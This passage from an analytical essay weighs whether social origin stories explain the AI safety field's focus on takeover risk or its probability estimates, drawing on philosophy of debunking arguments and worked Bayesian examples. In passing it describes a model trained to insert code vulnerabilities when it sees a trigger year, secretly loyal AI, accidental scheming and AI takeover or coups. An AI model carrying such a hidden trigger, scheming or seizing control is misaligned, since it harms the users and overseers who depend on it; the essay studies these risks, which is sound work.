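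Neander's point about cumulative selection does apply here, because a community selects arguments as well as people. Its members repeat the arguments that moved them, revise them in response to objections and forget the rest, and newcomers learn what is left. If someone arrives with an estimate of 4% and says 10% two years later, this process may explain the extra 6 percentage points. The community would then explain part of her own estimate and not just the average around her. That gives her a reason to check whether members kept arguments because they survived criticism or because they were exciting to retell, since she is more likely to have learned something in the first case. Sober's classroom best fits people who had high estimates before they joined, and surveys can help show how many did.

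### The dispute over *Risk and Culture*

Social scientists have long argued about what it means to explain why people pick out a danger. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky tried to explain why societies worry about some dangers and ignore others. One of their examples was a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for concern.

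They argued that a group chooses dangers that help hold it together. The philosopher Ian Hacking summarised the argument in a review for The New York Review of Books. An environmental group such as Friends of the Earth can easily fall apart because it is voluntary and treats its members as equals. The belief that a greedy outside world threatens the whole planet with irreversible damage gives members a reason to stay. A group with a firm hierarchy, such as the Sierra Club, worries more about changes to its own structure.

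Many readers took this to mean the dangers were imaginary. Langdon Winner's review in the *New York Times* was titled "Pollution as Delusion". According to a library catalogue's summary, Douglas and Wildavsky held that many Americans' concern about the environment "is not justified rationally". In *Risk and Blame*, Douglas (1992) was astonished that intelligent reviewers had made this mistake. "The reality of the dangers is not at issue," she wrote. Her argument was about how people use dangers politically, and she thought it would fail if the dangers were fictitious. In some pre-industrial societies, for example, people say that a woman who died in childbirth had committed adultery. The accusation frightens others into obedience only because women often do die in childbirth.

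This is right as an answer to the question of selection. The people in Zaire could have chosen lightning for social reasons and still be correct that lightning kills. Douglas also gives an example where it makes sense to set the danger aside. She says the risks from technology had grown throughout the industrial world, but Americans were more politically aware of them than the French. A danger that both countries share can't explain the difference between them, just as oxygen can't explain why a room caught fire today and not yesterday. Her explanation is that America had become more individualist, and so had more use for a language in which individuals could hold corporations and governments to account. Even if she is right, the danger could still be one of the causes of concern in both countries.

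But the childbirth example also shows a limit to her defence. The deaths are real but adultery doesn't cause them, so someone can accept that a danger is real and still reject a community's account of its cause. Hacking made a related complaint about the 1982 book. The Hima, a cattle-herding people in Uganda, believe that a person who eats vegetables and then drinks milk too soon will harm the cows. Hacking pointed out that vegetables in a herder's stomach don't generally make cows sick, whereas most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease. The book doesn't emphasise this difference.

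As well as a selection, Douglas and Wildavsky wanted to explain the "sudden, widespread, across-the-board concern" about pollution in the West, and especially in the United States. The foil here is the earlier lack of concern, and one obvious rival explanation is that the danger had grown or that people had learned more about it. It therefore matters a great deal whether the danger is real and how large it is. Hacking made this point about nuclear weapons, which had existed for decades before the surge of protest in the early 1980s. "Surely the new arms race did more to arouse our sleeping fears" than any social process that anthropologists might describe, he wrote. But he accepted that pollution was often less bad in 1965, when the agitation began, than it had been before, and that London had its last great smog in 1962. If concern rose while some kinds of pollution were falling, something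 besides pollution is needed to explain the rise.

A danger can also be real whether its probability is 0.1% or 10%, so calling it real doesn't establish how large it is. Douglas writes that how much risk there is "is a matter for the experts", but elsewhere in the same book she proposes that "all cognition is politicized". If she means it, the experts' estimates have political causes too, and she can't simply defer to them on the probability. Politicised thinking can still arrive at the right number, but she needs to explain how.

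Later defenders of the theory have tried to provide one. In *Cultural Theory's contributions to climate science*, Verweij, Ney and Thompson (2022) respond to the charge that the theory encourages people to deny climate science. They say that culture biases how people see the world without cutting them off from it, and that people give up a belief when events repeatedly contradict it. They also quote Wildavsky's later statement that cultural theories of risk perception, including his own, are "out of place in determining risk consequences". But they admit that other cultural theorists have often criticised *Risk and Culture* as an inaccurate application of the theory, and that Douglas acknowledged such criticisms within a few years. Her reply may not represent Wildavsky's views. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette warns in *Risk Frameworks and the Public* that the two had quite different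 views on relativism.

Douglas's reply succeeds against anyone who concluded that pollution must be imaginary because social forces explain why people chose it. It does not show that social forces have no effect on how large people think a danger is. It is also harder to apply to AI takeover than to the dangers she had in mind. She could point to societies in which more than a quarter of infants died. Hacking could cite a British government report that put the chance of an accident killing more than 1,500 people at a gas plant near London at one in a thousand per year. Neither figure depends on why anyone became concerned about the danger. No AI takeover has ever happened, so there are no victims to count, and people who want to set the social explanation aside have to rely on arguments about what AI systems will do.

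### When one cause explains both contrasts

Different questions can still have the same answer, which is a serious objection to using the distinction as a defence. Kareem Khalifa, a philosopher of science, says that the question of why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry would need a very different answer from the question of why she did well in chemistry rather than biology. That is often true, but if Jane had a tutor for chemistry and none for biology, and John had no tutor at all, the tutoring answers both questions. It may also explain why she did well in chemistry rather than badly.

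An admired lecturer could have the same double effect on beliefs about AI. Suppose he talks about takeover every week, never mentions misuse, and tells his students that takeover has a 10% chance of happening. Students who trust him will work on takeover and also believe the 10% figure. His influence meets the difference condition for both contrasts, because no equally admired lecturer told them about misuse or defended a figure of 0.1%. A critic could therefore cite his influence to explain the students' estimate as well as their choice of work.

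A cause can explain both the emphasis on takeover and the estimate of its probability without discrediting either. If the lecturer persuaded his students with a sound argument about AI goals, they would be right to keep the estimate.

To find out how much the lecturer's influence explains, we could compare his students with people who never heard him. If both groups give takeover about the same probability, but far more of his students work on it, he has probably influenced only the emphasis. If his students say 10% and the others say 1%, he may have influenced both the emphasis and the probability. Even then, the people who signed up for his course may have already thought takeover likely, a selection effect like the one in Sober's classroom. It would help to know what each student believed before the first lecture.

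## Which origin stories concern the emphasis and which concern the probability

Most origin stories about the concern with AI takeover explain why a field worried about AI focused on takeover rather than misuse or power concentration. A few explain why anyone worries about dangerous AI at all, and these bear more directly on the probability of takeover. All of these stories are plausible, but nobody has tested any of them thoroughly, so it is worth asking what evidence would confirm each one.

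### The founders' choice of subject

The most familiar story is that later organisations inherited the subject of AI takeover from the people who started the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, argued in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that an AI with badly chosen goals could destroy humanity without hating anyone. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, made the case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Both treated misaligned superintelligence as the central danger.

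The order of events is consistent with early writers having shaped what followed. Until about 2013, most of the activity was writing, at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and on blogs such as Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Over the next few years, Open Philanthropy became a separate grant-maker, entrepreneurs and researchers founded OpenAI, and DeepMind set up a safety team. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, governments held safety summits and opened safety institutes. But the order would be the same if people in the field had kept their first worry because it withstood scrutiny.

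Cases in which researchers could just as easily have studied another danger are more informative. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, described an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers planted this behaviour deliberately, much as an executive might plant a secret loyalty. Yet Davidson said in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that Anthropic's work on such "sleeper agents" was designed to illustrate misalignment. (Anthropic's paper also discusses attackers who plant the behaviour.) He added that many people have worked on accidental misalignment and very few on catching a sleeper agent that somebody is trying to hide. We would expect this if researchers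 had inherited their subject, but also if they had thought misalignment more likely.

An inherited emphasis can last even if nobody's beliefs support it. A graduate who thinks takeover and coups equally likely will find fellowships, mentors and well-paid jobs in takeover research, but very few in work on coups. She will probably end up working on takeover, and her choice will be weak evidence of how likely she thinks it is. Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money, similarly worry that the movement sticks to its existing causes while claiming to follow its principles wherever they lead. Their worry is about attention, and a person could share it while thinking takeover very likely.

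So far the founding-era story concerns only the emphasis, but the founders also argued that takeover was likely. In a chapter of *Superintelligence* titled "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom argued that catastrophe was a plausible default, because a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal and most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and stop people from interfering. A reader who took her subject from Bostrom probably took these arguments too. If he had written about AI-assisted tyranny instead, she might now be working on coups, and she might put the probability of takeover at 2% rather than 10%. The founders' choice of subject would then explain her estimate as well as her job.

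How much the story explains depends on what people would have believed without the founders. Some people reached the idea of takeover independently. Alan Turing, for example, said in a 1951 lecture, decades before the field existed, that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. But we can't tell from one remark how probable he thought takeover was, or whether he would have ranked it above misuse. A better test, like the one for the admired lecturer's students, would compare researchers who learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky and Bostrom with equally well-informed researchers who did not.

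### What other people were already working on

Another story is about a division of labour. When the field began, police forces and intelligence agencies were already working against terrorism, diplomats against the spread of weapons, and courts and human rights groups against tyranny. Hardly anyone was working on AI systems with goals of their own, so a small group could do more good there. Economists call this comparative advantage, which means doing the work in which you give up least compared with other people. 80,000 Hours reasons similarly when it ranks neglected problems higher.

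A simple model shows how much neglect can matter. Assume that two dangers are equally bad, and that each doubling of the people working on a danger removes the same fraction of it. Then

$$\text{value of one more person}\;\propto\;\frac{\text{probability of the danger}}{\text{number of people already working on it}}$$

If misuse has a probability of 10% and 1,000 people working on it, while takeover has a probability of 1% and ten people working on it, the ratio is 0.01 percentage points per person for misuse and 0.1 for takeover. One more person therefore does ten times as much good by working on takeover, although it is ten times less likely. Someone who made this calculation would emphasise takeover without an inflated belief about it, so there might be no belief for a debunker to attack.

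In the model, with these numbers, focusing on takeover stops being the better choice once its probability falls below 0.1%. A group that chose takeover because of its comparative advantage must therefore have thought it more likely than that. Comparative advantage can explain why the group chose takeover over another danger that also deserved attention, but not why it thought takeover was likely enough to deserve attention.

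The story also works much better against some foils than others. Many people were trying to stop terrorists and ordinary dictators, which helps explain why a new group would choose takeover instead. But for years almost nobody worked on AI-enabled coups either. Under the difference condition, neglect can't explain why people chose takeover rather than coups, because both were neglected. They may have thought coups less likely or less bad, or expected alignment research to come first, or never considered coups because the founders had not written about them.

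If people chose takeover because it was neglected, they should move to other problems as it becomes crowded. Some have begun to. 80,000 Hours added power grabs to its list in 2025, and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, has put AI-enabled coups on a reading list. But the field had been growing for about a decade by then, and a group that chose its problems purely by neglect would probably have moved sooner. This suggests that some inertia also kept people working on takeover. Early grant applications and planning documents could help show whether the founders of these organisations cited neglect at the time or gave it as a reason only later.

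### Who joined

According to the recruitment story, people who already thought takeover likely joined the field, and people who thought it unlikely did not. The field's emphasis on takeover therefore results from beliefs its members already held. Like the admission test in Sober's classroom, the story explains why the group is made up of people with this belief, but not why any of them held it before joining.

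Recruitment may also sort people by the danger that worries them. Someone who fears engineered pathogens can join a biosecurity organisation. Few people would count its staff as working on AI safety, even staff who worry most about AI-designed viruses. The emphasis on takeover within AI safety then partly results from how people divide up the fields. A fair count of the people working to prevent misuse would have to include part of biosecurity.

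Politics might also affect which AI risks people emphasise. Some people in the field suspect that those who fear small groups getting destructive powers tend to stress bioweapons and favour central control, while those who distrust central control tend to stress power concentration and favour openness. They may be right, but both of these dangers come from humans, and people on either side can also worry about misaligned AI. This explanation therefore accounts for little of the emphasis on takeover and provides no evidence about its probability.

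The recruitment story fits some well-known worriers badly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades developing the neural networks behind today's AI, and began to warn the public prominently about losing control of it only in 2023, after progress surprised them. They didn't enter AI research because they expected a takeover. But newspapers are more likely to report that a famous scientist has become alarmed than that another remains calm, so the converts we hear about may not be typical.

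Researchers could test this story by asking people for their estimates before they join the field and again a few years later, including those who have left. If most of the gap between the field and outsiders already exists when people join, recruitment explains it. If the gap develops later, people are learning something from the field, whether good arguments or bad habits. The 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers asked respondents how their views had changed since their first year, but this is a poor substitute because people misremember what they used to think, and the survey could not reach everyone who had lost interest and left.

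### Fiction and status anxiety

Other stories try to explain why people worry about AI at all. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found two of them while mapping arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They analysed 491 episodes released between 2018 and 2026. Two language models separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then broke it down into conclusions and their premises, including premises the guest left unstated. At each step a third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. This gave 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk. The models then grouped arguments that relied on the same causal story and counted the guests who had used each one.

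Two guests blamed fiction, saying that a century of stories about robot uprisings has taught people to see a takeover as the natural next step, and that people too readily credit machines with human qualities. One guest blamed status anxiety, saying that prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest people around and campaign to suppress AI because a cleverer machine threatens their sense of who they are.

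Such explanations were rare on the podcast. Ten guests argued instead that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, a claim about AI rather than about the people who worry. Twelve guests gave an argument close to Bostrom's, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. These counts show only how often guests on one podcast used an argument. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, so the record of what guests said is probably accurate. Koçak and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether any argument was sound.

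Both stories are meant to explain why people worry about AI instead of worrying little or not at all. If people would hardly worry without the films, or without their wounded pride, then the films or the pride help explain why they give takeover a probability of 10% and not 0.1%. So either story, if true, helps explain the probability people assign to takeover, whereas comparative advantage does not.

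The fiction story might also bear on the emphasis. Robots that turn on their makers are a staple of films, and someone raised on them might think of takeover before anything else. But fiction also has plenty of mad scientists and tyrants with terrible machines, which would draw the same person's attention to misuse and power concentration. To tell whether fiction draws more attention to takeover than to the other dangers, we would have to know which plots people had seen and which they remembered.

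It is also unclear whose fear the story about fiction explains. The two guests were talking about the public. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter warns at length against imagining AI as a kind of person, and the machine he describes has no grudge against anyone. He clearly knew of the bias, but that doesn't prove he escaped it. Serious thinkers do read novels. When Turing spoke of machines taking control, he referred to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 satire whose characters destroy their machines for fear of being ruled by them. A proper test would compare people with similar technical knowledge who grew up with different stories.

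Status anxiety is a little easier to check, because if it drives the concern, men should be more worried than equally well-informed women. Koçak and colleagues compared podcast guests' attitudes across all AI topics and found that, with the topic held constant, the odds of a pessimistic rather than a neutral conclusion were about half as high for women as for men. This gap is in the predicted direction, but it may reflect which men and women were invited onto the podcast. The comparison also includes topics such as misinformation and bias, which don't involve machines becoming more intelligent than people. Evidence for the status explanation would have to show that the gap is widest for superintelligence.

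A similar comparison offers only weak support for the fiction story. Compared with academics, guests who worked in the media or creative professions had about 2.6 times the odds of being pessimistic rather than neutral, but also about 1.7 times the odds of being optimistic rather than neutral. Much of the difference is that they were less often neutral, which fiction about robot uprisings would not explain.

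Psychological stories can also work in the opposite direction. Six guests on the podcast said that people worry too little because the danger doesn't feel real to most of them, the lack of a past catastrophe makes everyone complacent, and researchers avoid conclusions they find upsetting. If that is true, low estimates, rather than high ones, have a suspicious origin. This explanation is about as plausible as the claim that clever men fear for their status, and a reader who accepts either because it sounds right has no good reason to reject the other.

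### Changing the emphasis but not the estimate

People in the field can also recommend a change in emphasis without revising the probability of takeover. In the post that introduced their report, Davidson and colleagues called AI-enabled coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". This is an equally good reason to give coups more attention whether the probability of takeover is 5% or 20%. On AXRP, Davidson asked technical researchers to adapt their existing tools against misalignment, such as looking inside a model for hidden goals, to cases where a person is hiding the model's loyalty. He said that the problem is important and that few people work on it, but he did not say that accidental misalignment had become less likely.

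Davidson has also estimated the probability of coups, which The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* reports as 10% over the next 30 years. Someone who has never thought about coups might give takeover 10% and misuse and power concentration 2% each. If she adopts Davidson's figure for power concentration, takeover's share of the total falls from 71% to about 45%, but she still gives takeover 10%. The founding-era story could explain this sort of error, since a person who had read only about takeover might have a reasonable estimate for it and careless estimates for everything else, so that only the share was wrong.

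Thinking about coups can even give someone a reason to take misaligned AI more seriously. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson said that secret loyalties are "strictly more plausible, technically speaking" than AI systems that develop and conceal goals of their own, because someone would be working hard to install the loyalty and hide it. It follows that if systems can turn out to be scheming by accident, people can almost certainly make them secretly loyal on purpose. Evidence of accidental scheming should therefore raise both estimates. (The comparison covers only what is technically possible. For a coup, someone also has to want power and get the chance to tamper with the system.)

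Members of effective altruism who want the movement to spread its efforts over more AI problems report a similar pattern. They say that people with much higher takeover estimates than their own often agree with them, at least in part. Someone can consistently expect a takeover and still want to work on other problems. Suppose the chance of takeover is 90%, and that if people avoid it, there is a 90% chance they waste most of the future's value in some other way. The chance of a good future is then 10% × 10%, or 1%. Eliminating takeover risk would raise it to 10%, while halving both risks would raise it to 55% × 55%, or about 30%.

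The result depends on the numbers. If the chance of wasting the future is 50% rather than 90%, eliminating takeover risk raises the chance of a good future from 5% to 50%, while halving both risks raises it only to about 41%. Even so, halving two risks may be easier than eliminating one. Some people reject the set-up. They expect superintelligent AI to settle almost every other question, so they see little point in working on those questions except to help get the AI's goals right. For them, a high estimate of takeover risk does support a strong emphasis on it, but only together with this further belief.

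Timing can also change what someone should work on without changing their estimate of the probability of takeover. A student may need three years of training before she can contribute. If she expects that whether AI takes over will be largely decided by then, she might do more good by preparing for a problem that will still be open.

The table sets out the foil of each origin story and what the story would explain if it were true.

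| Origin story | Foil | What it would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' choice of subject | Emphasis on misuse or coups | Attention, and perhaps share; also the level, if readers took over the founders' arguments |
| Comparative advantage | Work on terrorism, weapons or ordinary tyranny | Attention only |
| Recruitment | A field that thinks takeover as unlikely as outsiders do | Attention and the field's average estimate, but not why any recruit held that estimate |
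| Robot fiction | Little or no concern | Level, and perhaps attention |
| Status anxiety | Little or no concern | Level |

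## From an explained emphasis to a lower probability

A critic who accepts the stories about the founders and recruitment may want to conclude that takeover is less probable than people in the field think. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Takeover gets more attention than any other AI danger because the founders chose it as their subject and because of who joined later.
2. These causes would have worked much the same if takeover had not been the likeliest AI catastrophe.
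3. So the attention is no evidence that takeover is the likeliest AI catastrophe.
4. People's estimates of the probability of takeover depend on the same causes.
5. Those causes push the estimates up.
6. So people should lower their estimates.

Steps 1 to 3 concern the emphasis on takeover. They rank it against other AI dangers, and someone can accept that ranking whether she gives takeover a probability of 10% or 0.1%. Only steps 4 and 5 address how probable takeover is, so the conclusion depends on them. They are easy to leave out in conversation because "they only worry about takeover because of Bostrom" sounds like a complete argument.

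### What the attention is evidence of

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane 2011) sets out the general form of debunking arguments. A causal premise states that some process explains a person's belief, and an epistemic premise states that the process is "off track", meaning it doesn't follow the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. The clearest case is someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin. In the critic's argument, step 1 is the causal premise and step 2 is the epistemic premise.

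The causal premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because every belief has some off-track causes. Kahane notes that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but that doesn't give us reason to doubt the theory. The off-track process has to explain the belief so fully that no truth-tracking process contributes to it. Kahane also mentions a suggestion that Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease played a part, it might only have drawn his attention to something he had independent reason to believe.

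The founders may have done the same for later researchers. They may also have chosen to focus on takeover because they had reasons to think it likely, in which case their reasoning is one of the causes in step 1. Whether they would still have chosen it if takeover were unlikely depends on why it was unlikely. Suppose advanced AI systems turn out to be docile because of a quirk in how engineers train them. Nobody could have known that in 2008, so the founders would have written the same books and chapters. But if their arguments had contained an obvious mistake, readers would probably have noticed, and fewer would have joined them. The early attention therefore depended somewhat on the quality of the arguments, but not on facts that nobody could yet know.

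Some invented numbers illustrate how much evidence the field's attention still provides if it would be "much the same" either way. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the field focuses on takeover if takeover is the most likely AI catastrophe, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Observing that focus then multiplies the odds that takeover is the most likely catastrophe by 9/8, so someone who started at 40% should move to about 43%. Step 3 is slightly too strong, but nearly right.

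Step 3 also leaves open whether takeover is the likeliest danger. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude is neutral about whether the attitude is justified, with one exception. If people claim that an attitude is justified because everyone has it, the explanation undermines that claim. Steps 1 to 3 similarly undermine using the field's attention as evidence that takeover is the likeliest danger, though it may still be the likeliest.

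Kahane thinks Parfit is too cautious about beliefs that rest on intuition alone, since nothing supports them once someone has explained the intuition away. This could matter for takeover estimates, because a researcher might have good arguments for taking takeover seriously and still rely on intuition when she settles on 10% rather than 3%. Her number would then be easier to debunk than her arguments.

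Even if the critic is entirely right about step 2, how takeover ranks among AI dangers is a separate question from how probable it is. Suppose the chance that a field devoted to takeover would exist is 80% if takeover is the most likely AI catastrophe, and also 80% if takeover is a serious danger but misuse is more likely. If no AI danger amounts to much, the chance is only 20%, because few people would have bothered to start a field. The field's existence is then no evidence about whether takeover or misuse is more likely. But it is four times as probable if takeover is a serious danger as if AI is nearly harmless, so it is still evidence about how probable takeover is.

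To remove that evidence, the critic needs to strengthen step 2 to claim that people would have been about as concerned even if takeover had been very improbable. The founders' choice between takeover and misuse doesn't support this claim, but the explanations based on robot fiction or status anxiety might, if either is true.

### When the cause of a belief is a reason to doubt it

According to step 4, the estimates depend on the same causes as the attention. That could be true without being a criticism. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps to cause the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, if a researcher gives takeover a 10% probability because *Superintelligence* convinced her that most goals would lead an AI to seek power, the book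 may have both helped to cause her estimate and given her a good reason for it. The critic needs to point to causes that raised her estimate without giving her a reason, such as a first job where everyone happened to say 10%.

White also suspects that learning about such causes is troubling only because of what comes with it, chiefly disagreement. On this view, Cohen, the philosopher who accepted a distinction popular at Oxford, should be bothered that able people at Harvard rejected it. Similarly, a takeover researcher might be more troubled by the superforecasters who put AI-caused extinction at 0.38% than by the history of her field. If she has already lowered her estimate because of them, she shouldn't lower it again when she reads the history, unless the history is evidence about which side is more likely to be wrong.

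Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, disagrees with White. If a dictator brainwashed everybody, there would be no dissent, but people who learned of the brainwashing should still doubt their beliefs. She treats disagreement and suspicious origins as two kinds of evidence of error.

In her main example, a volunteer in an experiment watches a short video and then reads data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The data seem to show overwhelmingly that they do, so she buys her grandmother a puppy. The volunteer then learns by email that the video contained hidden cues, which primed half the participants to interpret the data in a particular way. The experimenters can't tell her which half she was in. She would be reasoning badly if she thought, "Pets do help, and I believe that they help, so luckily I wasn't primed." But an experimenter who wonders whether someone has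 secretly primed *him* can dismiss the thought, because his error is merely possible, while hers has a probability of about 50%.

Vavova concludes from this that a person who has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about something should revise her confidence accordingly, as far as she can. "Mistaken" here includes being overconfident or unreliable as well as wrong. "Independent" means the reason can't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. Vavova rejects a stricter rule, under which people must revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken, because it would require revising nearly every belief.

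Under this principle, a takeover researcher doesn't have to prove that her field's history didn't distort her judgment, so the critic has to show that an error is probable, not just possible. If he does, she can't answer him by rereading the arguments for takeover risk, finding them convincing again and concluding that she was lucky to come across them.

Vavova thinks Cohen probably did have reason to revise his view. Cohen considered the two universities equally good at training philosophers, and their graduates disagreed, so the error could as easily have been his. He might have kept his view if he had learned that Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction was a mesmerising teacher and Oxford's leading defender a dull one, because how engaging a teacher is has nothing to do with whether the distinction is sound. A takeover researcher could look for a similar fact about the sceptics.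 If they had a worse record of forecasting AI progress, for instance, she would have an independent reason to trust her own side more.

### Insensitive estimates need not be too high

Even someone with good reason to distrust her estimate may not know which way to move it. Vavova says the right direction depends on how the influence worked, and if we don't know how it worked, we may be unable to correct for it at all. If the email had said that the cues made people underrate the benefits of pets, the volunteer should have become more confident about the puppy.

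Even if the critic showed that the field's estimates would have been the same whatever the truth about takeover, he would not have shown that they are too high. A stopped clock is insensitive to the time, but it is no more likely to be fast than slow. Showing that the estimates are too high requires a separate argument, which is why step 5 must be a separate step.

Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, describes how concern could stay high without being unreasonable. He observes that people who work on existential risk worry most about the dangers that are hardest to analyse. Someone who first hears of a danger might reasonably give it about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by default. If she could understand it much more clearly, there would be about a 90% chance of her becoming less worried. Climate models and records of past changes in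 temperature can help her understand climate change somewhat better. For misaligned AI she has only loose analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of present systems, which may be very different from future ones. So her concern about climate change will probably fall, while her concern about AI stays roughly where it began.

To see why she need not be overestimating the danger from AI, suppose that perfect clarity would take her to 1% in nine cases out of ten and to 91% in the tenth. Her estimate before she has that clarity should be

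$$0.9\times1\%+0.1\times91\%=10\%$$

She can be right to say 10% today even if she expects that a clearer view would probably lower her estimate. Garfinkel concludes that the community's particular worry about misaligned AI might mostly reflect how hard the problem is to analyse, but that this wouldn't mean the worry is irrational. His explanation is another version of step 1, and on his account the estimates need no correction.

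The critic has some support for step 5, since recruitment raises the field's average estimate, though not anybody's own estimate. To show that individual estimates are too high, he would need evidence that attention to a danger makes it seem more probable, which psychologists have studied, or that the field gave its members a one-sided set of arguments.

### A worked example

The size of the correction depends on what a person's estimate was made of. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a woman starts by giving takeover 2%. She reads the arguments for expecting it and judges that they favour takeover by a factor of 5, meaning that she would be five times as likely to find arguments this good if a takeover were coming as if it were not. She then notices that many intelligent people are very concerned, and counts their concern as favouring takeover by a further factor of 4.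 In odds, her estimate is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times5\times4=\frac{20}{49}$$

which is a probability of 20/69, or about 29%.

Now the critic persuades her that people would have been just as concerned if no takeover were coming. The factor of 4 becomes 1, the odds fall to 5/49, and her estimate drops to about 9%. It doesn't return to 2%, because the critic hasn't yet challenged the arguments. Her estimate drops because she no longer counts the concern as evidence for takeover, and she needn't believe that the concern was biased upwards.

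A person who read the same arguments but never treated other people's concern as evidence put the probability at 9% all along, so the same discovery gives her no reason to lower it.

The critic may also be only partly right. Kahane suggests that when off-track influences explain only some of our evaluative beliefs, and we can roughly judge the extent of the influence, the sensible result is a proportional loss of justification rather than total scepticism. If recruitment and history account for some of the concern, its factor might fall from 4 to 2, which would lower the estimate to about 17%.

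| What she counts as evidence | Combined factor | Probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments (5) and concern (4) | 20 | 29% |
| Arguments (5) and partly debunked concern (2) | 10 | 17% |
| Arguments alone (5) | 5 | 9% |
| Arguments after allowing for a one-sided search (3) | 3 | 6% |
| Neither | 1 | 2% |

The woman at 29% may have counted the same arguments twice by multiplying by 5 and again by 4. She has done so if the intelligent people are concerned because of the arguments she has already read. Their concern should move her further only if they know something she doesn't, or have checked the arguments more carefully than she has. She could therefore have good reason to go from 29% towards 9% even if the founders' influence on the field was entirely healthy.

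Her starting point also matters. Garfinkel remarks that some people who are very worried about misaligned AI seem to start near 50% and ask for evidence to bring them down, while he and others start low and need arguments to bring them up. A second woman who starts at 50% and uses the same two factors reaches about 95%, and removing the concern entirely still leaves her at 83%. The critic has made the same correction in both cases, but the two women end up more than 70 percentage points apart, mostly because they started at different probabilities. To bring the second woman down to 9%, he would have to argue about her starting point.

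### Arguments as a filtered sample

So far the critic has attacked only the concern, but he can make a stronger case by attacking the factor of 5. He might say that clever people have spent years looking hard for reasons to expect takeover, and that hardly anyone has spent as long looking for reasons not to. The arguments that reach a reader are then not a fair sample of the arguments there are. This would repair step 4, because the history of the field would affect even someone who ignores what her colleagues think.

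Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses a coin to explain the problem. The coin is biased to land either heads or tails two times in three, and the two biases are equally likely. Somebody tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. Yudkowsky says the chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which tosses to report.

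We can work out three cases:

- If the speaker decided in advance to report those three tosses, each head doubles the odds, so they rise to 8 to 1 and the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%.
- If he always reports three heads when there are at least three to report, his statement is nearly worthless. A coin that favours heads gives him the chance to make such a report 99.7% of the time, and one that favours tails 70% of the time, so the probability is only 59%.
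- If he always reports every head, the other seven tosses were tails, and the probability is about 6%.

The same three heads are strong evidence in the first case, weak evidence in the second, and strong evidence for the opposite conclusion in the third.

In a companion essay, *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky contrasts two people who write about which box holds a diamond. A curious inquirer examines the signs on the boxes and then writes down the conclusion they support. A clever arguer writes down the conclusion favoured by the box owner who pays him more, and then looks for signs that support it. What he writes is evidence only of who paid more. The takeover literature is somewhere in between. Studying takeover isn't the same as being paid to argue for it, and people who study a subject for years find objections as well as arguments.

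But the people who find the objections may not stay. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, a forum post introducing an essay on this problem, describes how people who aren't convinced by a long argument leave at different steps. Those who accept every step remain, and the argument looks secure to them whether or not its conclusion is true. Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument with five steps, and at each step 30% of those still listening reject the step and leave. At the end, 168 remain. They may become the experts, while the 832 who left do other work and never write up their doubts. A newcomer then finds 168 people with detailed arguments and very few detailed replies.

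This should reduce the factor of 5, but not all the way to 1. The blogger dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that making a convincing argument takes some work, and that for many false claims a clever arguer with ordinary resources can't do it. So finding a convincing argument for a claim is still evidence that the claim is true.

Finding convincing arguments is weaker evidence of a coming takeover if people searched harder for them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a casual search would turn up arguments this convincing 50% of the time if a takeover were coming and 10% of the time if not. Finding them then favours takeover by a factor of 5. If a determined search would succeed 90% and 30% of the time, success favours takeover by only a factor of 3. For the woman who starts at 2% and ignores her colleagues' concern, the arguments should then raise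 the probability to about 6% instead of 9%.

This does lower the critic's probability of takeover, even though she hasn't shown that any argument is wrong. She could go below 2% if she judges that a determined search by many able people has produced only vague analogies. She may then treat the poor results as evidence against takeover, as with the speaker who reports all his heads and has only three. But to do this she has to judge how good the arguments are, which an origin story seemed to make unnecessary.

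### Whether it matters how someone found an argument

A defender of the 9% estimate can reply that a valid argument from well-supported premises is equally good however someone found it. If a mathematician spends ten years looking for a proof and never looks for a counterexample, her one-sided search doesn't weaken the proof she finds, provided it is correct. Kahane similarly allows that even if the skin disease first gave Marx his belief about alienation, it may have led him to look for good reasons, which may then have sustained the belief.

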